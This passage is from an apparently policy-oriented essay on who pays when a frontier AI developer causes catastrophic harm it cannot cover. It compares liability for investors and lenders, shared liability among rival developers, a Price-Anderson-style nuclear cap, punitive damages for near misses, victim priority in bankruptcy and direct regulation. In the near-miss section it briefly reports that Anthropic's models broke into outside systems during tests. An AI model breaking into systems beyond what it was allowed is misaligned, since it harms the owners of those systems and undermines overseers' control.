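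Companies created for a single deal could be held liable for damages they cannot pay. The company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic presumably owns little besides the chips. Broadcom's guarantee protects that company's lenders, but victims could not claim on it. Making the leasing company liable would therefore achieve little unless the law also made its backers liable.

The more harm a developer might leave unpaid, the further foreign and state-owned funds could outbid investors whom American courts can reach. With $100 billion of unpaid harm, an investor with 10% of a $965 billion company saves an average of $50 million a year by being beyond the courts' reach. That is tiny for a stake worth $96.5 billion, and unlikely to decide who owns it. With $1 trillion of unpaid harm, the saving is $500 million a year, so the rule would be easiest to undermine where the potential harm was greatest.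 After a catastrophe, a court could seize a fund's American assets, but the fund's stake in the developer would by then be worth little.

Large companies could also acquire developers, as SpaceX did with xAI. If Amazon bought the developer that has $20 billion and ran it as a division, victims of the $120 billion attack could claim against all of Amazon's assets and would probably receive full compensation. A parent can also inspect everything and order the developer to install the safeguard. This looks like an improvement over a dozen scattered investors, none of whom can do either.

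But nobody outside would then finance the developer separately or have a reason to examine it. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages and had to cover rockets as well as AI. Losing outside monitoring matters most if the parent is itself in a hurry, since no lender or co-investor could object. A parent could also regain limited liability by keeping the developer in a subsidiary with little money.

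### When dearer capital is the aim

A higher cost of capital can reduce risk even if no financier monitors anything. Suppose a new model needs $10 billion of capital and would earn 13% a year, while investors want 12%. They would make $100 million a year more than from their next-best investment. But the model would add a 0.5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm that the developer could not pay for. That averages $500 million a year, which investors don't have to consider. If the model has no other benefits, building it costs society a net $400 million a year. Investors who were liable for the harm would want a 17% return, so the project would not go ahead.

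Financiers could decide to charge more with only a rough idea of how dangerous frontier models are, without understanding the developer's safeguards. People who think the industry is building too much too fast would see more expensive capital as the purpose of the liability rule rather than an unfortunate side effect.

A manager deciding whether to build this model should compare the $500 million with the $100 million the model would earn for shareholders, not with the value of the entire company, so the 0.05% figure is a poor guide to whether Anthropic would change its plans. The comparison will affect the decision only if investors connect the extra risk to this model and the managers care about the share price. A lender financing only this project would make that connection automatically.

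The same charge can be wasteful. If the model were worth $1 billion a year more to its users than they paid for it, cancelling it would cost society $600 million a year. If a developer outside the law's jurisdiction built a similar model instead, the danger would remain and the liable investors would only have lost the business. Investors who overestimated the risk could also stop projects whose benefits justified the actual risk.

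If financiers charge more to cover their liability but nobody changes their behavior, the extra return pays, on average, for compensation that victims would not otherwise receive. Society loses only the cost of lawyers and collection, but the higher charge prevents no accidents.

### Racing, rivals and disbelief

Investors may understand the danger and still want a developer to hurry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to use its models to build better models, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. By the earlier calculation, halving a 1% risk of $100 billion in unpaid harm would reduce the present value of shareholders' expected liability by about $5.6 billion. A delay that reduced Anthropic's value by 1% would cost them nearly three times as much.

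AI developers can be cautious despite competition. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Neither company's investors were liable for unpaid harm at the time, so the companies slowed down for other reasons.

Some investors own shares in several competing developers. Anthropic's backers include Google, the chip maker Nvidia and Microsoft, which is also a major shareholder in OpenAI (Fortune (2026)). Such investors lose less when one developer slows down, because its rivals may gain. Suppose a delay lowers one developer's value by $15 billion and raises a rival's by $10 billion. An investor with 10% of the first developer loses $1.5 billion, but one with 10% of both loses only $500 million. A shared owner also has more to lose from an accident, since it can hurt more than one developer. Anthropic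 warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm its business. An index fund that owned every developer would have the strongest financial reason to want all of them to be careful.

Google's position is different because it builds its own models. It profits if Anthropic does well, but also if Anthropic's customers move to Gemini. It would look suspicious if Google demanded that Anthropic do more testing, and competition authorities might object if a shared owner asked two rivals to slow down together.

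Nvidia sells chips across the industry, so it gains when the industry grows. Rolfes explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Nvidia is backing large amounts of debt for OpenAI, which will buy Nvidia's chips in return. Cloud companies likewise lend to developers that spend the money on cloud computing. Such suppliers might accept some liability as a cost of making the sale.

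Other investors may not believe the danger is large. Rolfes regards misbehaving AI as a real investment risk, but "less as a science-fiction 'rogue AI' problem" than as an operational one that could lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost trust. This view is sensible for most incidents, but it could leave out the rare disaster that would create the largest liability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor could accept that estimate and still buy the shares, because no court would exist to enforce liability after human extinction.

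Liability has less effect on investors who think the risk is small. If an investor believed the chance of the attack was a tenth of the true figure, it would expect the safeguard to save only $50 million a year and would see no reason to spend $200 million on it. When investors disagree, the most worried will tend to sell to the least worried, so the developer could end up owned mainly by people who expect never to pay.

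### Which financiers would do more than charge

Financiers have the most influence before they provide the money. A venture firm that supplies a quarter of a small developer's funding can refuse to invest until it has seen test results or the developer has hired an evaluator. A $100 billion liability would also be large compared with the value of the firm's stake. Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash after its listing, so it could turn away an investor that made such demands. Liability would therefore be more likely to produce monitoring at new or struggling developers than at the leading ones, although the leaders build the most capable models.

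Among the financiers of leading developers, suppliers of chips and computing power are the best candidates to monitor safety. They have money, technical staff and contracts that the developer cannot easily replace. They would probably enforce a few easily verified conditions rather than judge whether a model was safe. The verdicts in the table assume that the law makes each financier liable for a share of uncompensated harm and includes a safe harbour for oversight.

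| Financier | What would limit monitoring | Likely response to liability |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google, as shareholders in Anthropic | No votes; Google is also a rival | Mostly charge more; press for safeguards through their cloud contracts if at all |
| Microsoft, as a shareholder in OpenAI | Profits from early releases | Monitor, if it has a say over releases |
| Chip and cloud companies that extend credit | Earn more when developers grow | Require a few checkable safeguards, and charge more |
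| Banks and bondholders that finance chips or data centres | Know little about models; can lend to others | Charge more or stop lending |
| Venture firms in a small developer | May lack the money to pay a large bill | Monitor before investing |
| Foreign state funds | Courts may be unable to collect | Little change; may buy out liable investors |
| Index funds | Small stakes and few votes; cannot easily sell | Accept a lower return; support caution where they have votes |
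| Individual shareholders | Too little at stake to investigate | Pay slightly less for the shares |
| Founders and the OpenAI Foundation | Much of their wealth disappears in the accident | Little change, despite having the most control |
| A parent that owns the whole developer | May itself be racing | Monitor closely, unless a subsidiary shields it from the bill |
| Insurers | Low policy limits; few experts | Require basic safeguards, and charge more |

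## Other ways to deal with harm a developer cannot pay for

Most of the financiers who could pay for a catastrophe have little influence over a developer's safety. Founders have the most influence but not enough money to pay. The table compares five alternatives lawmakers have to making financiers liable, applied to the developer with $20 billion whose model has a 1% yearly chance of causing the $100 billion attack.

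| Approach | Who pays | Who gains a reason to monitor | Harm too large for anyone to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals share the unpaid harm | The developer, then other developers | Other developers | Stays with the victims, and may bankrupt the whole industry |
| Nuclear-style liability with a cap | The developer's insurer, then other developers | Insurers and other developers | Congress decides whether to pay |
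| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer, before any catastrophe | The developer itself | The developer pays for part of the risk, but later victims get nothing extra |
| Victims rank ahead of secured lenders | The developer and its lenders, up to the value of its assets | Lenders | Stays with the victims |
| Direct regulation | The developer pays for safeguards | A regulator | Prevention does not depend on anyone's ability to pay, but victims get nothing extra |

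### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the harm, all the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, which collect money from other insurers to pay a failed insurer's policyholders. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

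Suppose the developer has four equally risky rivals. After the attack, each would owe $20 billion of the unpaid $80 billion. The $200 million safeguard would save each rival an average of $100 million a year. The rivals could split the cost of the safeguard, at $50 million each, and still save money, though each would prefer that the other three pay for it.

The developer's own incentive would stay the same under Friedman's simplest version, because rivals pay only after the developer has run out of money. The safeguard would still save the developer just $100 million a year. If rivals started paying once the bill reached $10 billion, it would save the developer only $50 million a year. Friedman would still consider making rivals pay before the developer runs out of money in some cases, such as when a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with a less scrupulous owner. The developer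 could then repay its rivals over time.

Friedman also expects developers to become safer to reduce their share of other companies' bills. But that share would depend on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size, so installing a safeguard would not change it.

Most of the extra care would therefore have to come from pressure from rivals. Friedman argues that developers understand the technology better than regulators and can act faster. They have the same advantage over most investors, since a rival's engineers could interpret test results that a bank would struggle to understand. Developers would also have more reason to share safety tools, because their rivals' accidents would cost them money.

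Rivals, however, have no votes at the developer and usually no supply contract to withhold, so they would need the developer to agree to common standards or outside audits. The developer might suspect that they wanted to slow it down, as Anthropic might suspect of SpaceX.

Such agreements could also break competition law. An article in Lawfare warns that even the possibility of an antitrust case could deter developers from cooperating on safety. American competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones, according to the Mercatus Center. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would need limits, because developers could use safety agreements to keep prices high or set standards that only the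 largest companies could afford to meet.

The more serious problem is that one accident could bankrupt every frontier developer. If each of the four rivals also had $20 billion, paying for the attack would take all of it. Guaranty associations can usually cope because one failed insurer is small compared with the rest of the industry. There are only a few frontier developers, and they would have to pay just as customers and investors were losing confidence in AI.

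Google could pay more than most other developers. It would owe money for a catastrophe at Anthropic because it builds frontier models itself, even though its non-voting shares in Anthropic would not make it liable under a rule based on control. Capping each rival's contribution would protect smaller developers, but it would leave more harm uncompensated.

### How nuclear law divides the bill

American reactor owners share liability for one another's accidents, up to a cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the scheme, which Congress created in 1957 because the industry said it could not develop without limits on liability. The owner of each site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus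 a 5% surcharge. The insurance and the owners' payments together provide about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether victims get more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, also cap what owners must pay for an accident at about $24.7 million per reactor a year. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay $500 million and the owners would owe $100 million per reactor, spread over five years. If it did $100 billion of damage, Congress would have to decide what to do about the nearly $84 billion left uncovered.

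The government originally promised to pay up to $500 million beyond what the private insurance covered. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explain that payments from other reactor owners had replaced that promise for large reactors by 1982, when the country had 80 of them. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion second layer.

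No American nuclear accident has yet cost enough to draw on that layer. The worst, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

The nuclear industry monitors itself closely. Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the insurers' pool sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. The owners have their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It once got two senior executives dismissed by telling their company's board and the NRC about ignored warnings.

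The shared bill probably explains little of this, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks for Friedman's view that companies can police one another. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a 5% chance over ten years of an accident that damages a reactor core, apparently across all the country's reactors. Even if every such accident triggered the maximum payment, owners would pay an average of only about $830,000 a year per reactor. Trout credits peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust and the constant threat of regulation.

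A reactor's owner also has a strong reason to prevent accidents even without liability to outsiders. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid. By contrast, a cyberattack could cause $100 billion of damage without harming the developer's chips or erasing its model.

### What happens to suppliers and lenders

Nuclear law concentrates liability on the operator, a practice known as channelling. Under most of the international treaties, victims can sue only the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* explains that American state laws do not allow this, so under the Price-Anderson Act victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays.

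The U.S. Code extends this protection to "any other person who may be liable for public liability". It does not mention lenders, but the wording seems broad enough to include them. If so, a bank that financed a reactor could still lose its loan in an accident, but the scheme would ordinarily pay any damages the bank owed to victims.

India took a different approach in 2010, when it gave operators a legal right to recover money from suppliers, but it repealed that law in December 2025. An operator can now recover only if its contract with the supplier provides for it or if someone meant to cause the damage.

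Channelling is nearly the opposite of extended liability. Amazon, Google and Broadcom would not be liable to victims for financing Anthropic if Congress applied channelling to AI. As under a safe harbour, they could oversee Anthropic's safety without legal risk but would have little financial reason to do so.

### The case for a cap, and the objection that it is a subsidy

Trout would adapt this system to AI by making developers alone liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. They would be liable regardless of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that developers are usually best placed to prevent the harm. Making them solely liable would also reduce litigation and stop a single accident from triggering claims on many companies' policies.

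The liability cap is meant to keep insurance affordable. Trout thinks it would make developers only slightly less careful, because what a company can pay already limits its liability, and lawmakers could set the cap well above that amount. In 2024 Trout expected raising a cap far beyond $200 billion to make developers reduce their activity but not take more care.

Anthropic has since acquired about $240 billion, so a $200 billion cap would now reduce what victims could collect from it by up to about $40 billion. If Anthropic had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the cap would reduce its payments to victims by an average of $400 million a year. By Trout's reasoning, the cap should be higher.

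Critics call the Price-Anderson cap a subsidy because it spares reactor owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the subsidy is probably worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. A similar estimate for AI would depend on how often catastrophes would exceed a cap, which nobody knows.

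Insurers seem to regard AI as riskier than nuclear power. An average nuclear site pays about $1.5 million a year for $500 million of cover. Insurers quoted Trout 6% to 10% of the amount covered for AI catastrophes, so the same cover would cost a developer $30 million to $50 million.

Whether a subsidy is a mistake depends partly on whether society wants more frontier AI. Trout argues for affordable premiums because AI may bring large benefits that developers are not paid for.

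Removing the cap does not guarantee that the company responsible will pay. Japanese nuclear operators have unlimited liability, but when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, the law required them to have only ¥120 billion available. According to the World Nuclear Association, evacuees had received more than ¥11 trillion by late 2025, about ninety times that amount. The government set up an institution to pay them, funded by government bonds and other nuclear companies. In 2022 Japan's Board of Audit reported that Fukushima's operator, Tepco, might take up to 42 years to repay its share.

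CSIS recommends a layered government backstop modeled on Price-Anderson. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests raising some of the money to pay for a catastrophe through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but lose it if a specified disaster happens. Victims would not have to pursue these investors for payment, and the interest rate would show how dangerous investors thought a developer was.

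### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would charge developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, while they are still in business and able to pay. When a developer causes a smaller accident that reveals such a risk, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

To charge for the whole risk, a court would divide the expected unpaid harm from the developer's conduct by the chance that the same conduct would lead to a near miss. In the example, the attack has a 1% yearly chance of leaving $80 billion unpaid, which averages $800 million a year. If the same weakness has a 10% yearly chance of causing a minor attack that does $50 million of damage, the punitive damages for a minor attack would be $8 billion ($800 million divided by 10%).

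If the safeguard halves the chance of both attacks, it saves the developer an average of $400 million a year in punitive damages. It also saves $100 million on the large attack, for a total of $500 million, so the developer installs it. The developer has the right incentive even though it could never pay for the catastrophe and no financier is liable.

The court has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and the award depends heavily on that estimate. The court would award $800 million if it put the yearly chance of the large attack at 0.1%, but $80 billion, four times what the developer has, if it put the chance at 10%. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise these estimates and to vary widely in them, and suggests that developers might get a more reliable return from spending on good lawyers than on safety research.

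Trout also doubts that such awards would be constitutional. In the example, the punitive damages are 160 times the actual harm, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten times the harm or more will rarely be acceptable. Lawmakers or courts would have to establish that punishing a developer for the risk it created is different from punishing it for the harm it did.

A developer might also reduce near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could block the clumsy requests that lead to minor attacks without stopping expert attackers. If minor attacks became half as common and courts kept awarding $8 billion, the developer would save $400 million a year even though the large attack was as likely as before. To remove that saving, courts would have to notice the change and double the award.

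Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses. Anthropic publicly disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, but a company facing an $8 billion penalty might not have disclosed it. The proposal would work better if the law required developers to report such incidents.

Even accurately calculated punitive damages can exceed a developer's assets. If a possible catastrophe would do $20 trillion of harm and its chance were more than about one in 10,000 a year, the correct award for a near miss would be more than $20 billion. The awards also would not benefit the victims of an actual catastrophe, who could receive less because paying the awards had left the developer with less money.

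Trout instead proposes that the government charge every developer a fee before each large training run, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including developers. Respondents would be rewarded for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this gives each of them an incentive to answer honestly as long as most of the others do. The fees could fund safety research.

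A fee can be charged without waiting for a near miss, and the developer pays for the risk even if the catastrophe would leave no court to hear the case. But Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on the answers would be the same whether or not the developer used safeguards. Trout criticizes the government's old nuclear fees for a similar flaw. They depended on a reactor's maximum power, so they gave owners no reason to run it more carefully.

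### Paying victims before secured lenders

Bankruptcy law could make lenders bear some of the cost of the harm without letting anyone sue them. In the earlier example of a developer with $30 billion of assets, a bank with a $10 billion secured loan is repaid in full, which leaves $20 billion for the victims. If victims ranked first, they would get the whole $30 billion and the bank would get nothing.

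The bank's loss could never exceed its loan. Under full lender liability, by contrast, it would also have to find the remaining $70 billion.

| Rule | What the attack costs the bank | Extra yearly interest to cover a 1% risk | What the safeguard saves the bank each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank ranks first | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Victims rank first | $10 billion | 1 percentage point | $50 million |
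| Bank liable for all unpaid harm | $80 billion | 8 percentage points | $400 million |

The developer saves another $100 million a year in each case. If victims ranked first, the developer and the bank would together save $150 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. Both would gain from paying for the safeguard only if the developer's assets exceeded $40 billion. Giving victims priority therefore makes lenders consider potential harm, but only up to the value of the developer's assets.

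The rule has the advantage of being hard to escape. A court distributing the developer's assets can leave a foreign bank unpaid, even though it might never collect damages from that bank. The rule affects a lender even if it does not have $80 billion, and the lender's exposure does not increase if it reads test results or demands safeguards. The lender also cannot fail because of a bill larger than its loan, which limits the harm to its depositors.

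The developer could still avoid the rule by leasing its chips, because victims cannot claim property that belongs to another company. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to treat some leases as loans. They would also have to decide whether victims should rank ahead of unsecured creditors. If the developer in the example also owed its cloud suppliers $50 billion, victims would get $13.3 billion under current rules and $30 billion if they ranked ahead of everyone.

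The closest evidence comes from the Apex Oil ruling, which left less money for some lenders. It was followed by higher interest rates and less pollution at financially weak companies. Higher interest rates can also weaken an owner's incentive to take care, as in Pitchford's model, but this effect should be much smaller when lenders can lose only their loans.

### Requiring the safeguard directly

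A regulator could order the developer to install the safeguard. Leaving it out saves the developer $200 million a year and costs it $100 million in expected damages, a net gain of $100 million. If the regulator catches violations half the time, a fine of more than $200 million is enough to make the developer comply. A company with $20 billion can pay that fine, even though it could not pay for the damage from the attack.

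The regulator has to know that the safeguard exists, roughly what it costs and how well it works. It also needs staff who can check that the developer has put the safeguard in place. Liability leaves those judgments to the developer, which usually knows more. Friedman doubts that regulators can keep up, and gives the example of a rule that requires audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models made dangerous by better designs. Outside evaluators could help, and a regulator could legally require developers to give them the kind of access that METR now has only because Anthropic allows it.

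A regulator that chooses the wrong safeguards does not pay for the resulting accident, so it has less to lose than a liable insurer or investor. Governments may also relax rules to help their own developers compete. Liability does not remove either problem, since courts can misjudge whether a developer was careful enough and legislatures can cap damages. But a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that the rules don't cover.

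Nuclear law combines liability with safety regulation. Reactor owners need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can require new safety measures, as it did after Fukushima. A country that copied only the insurance and the liability cap would leave out much of what makes reactors safe. Regulation matters even more for the contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The government covers their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, so the prospect of paying victims gives them little reason to be careful. The law allows the department to fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face prosecution for knowing violations.

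*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits if they meet safety standards. Government-authorized private bodies would certify developers that opted in, and victims could not sue a certified developer over its customers' misuse of its models. If the attacker in the example were a customer, the victims could not recover even the $20 billion from the developer. The developer would also save nothing by installing a safeguard that its certifier did not require. The plan therefore depends on the certifiers' standards. Weil objects in AI Frontiers that letting developers choose who audits them creates a conflict of interest.

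Keeping liability alongside regulation avoids this weakness. The regulator can require the precautions it is able to check, and the threat of damages still gives the developer a reason to take others. If the developer broke the rules, victims could also prove negligence more easily.

Regulation could make liable financiers more useful, too. If a regulator required every developer to report near misses and take the same safety tests, investors and lenders could tell more easily which developers were careful and charge them less.
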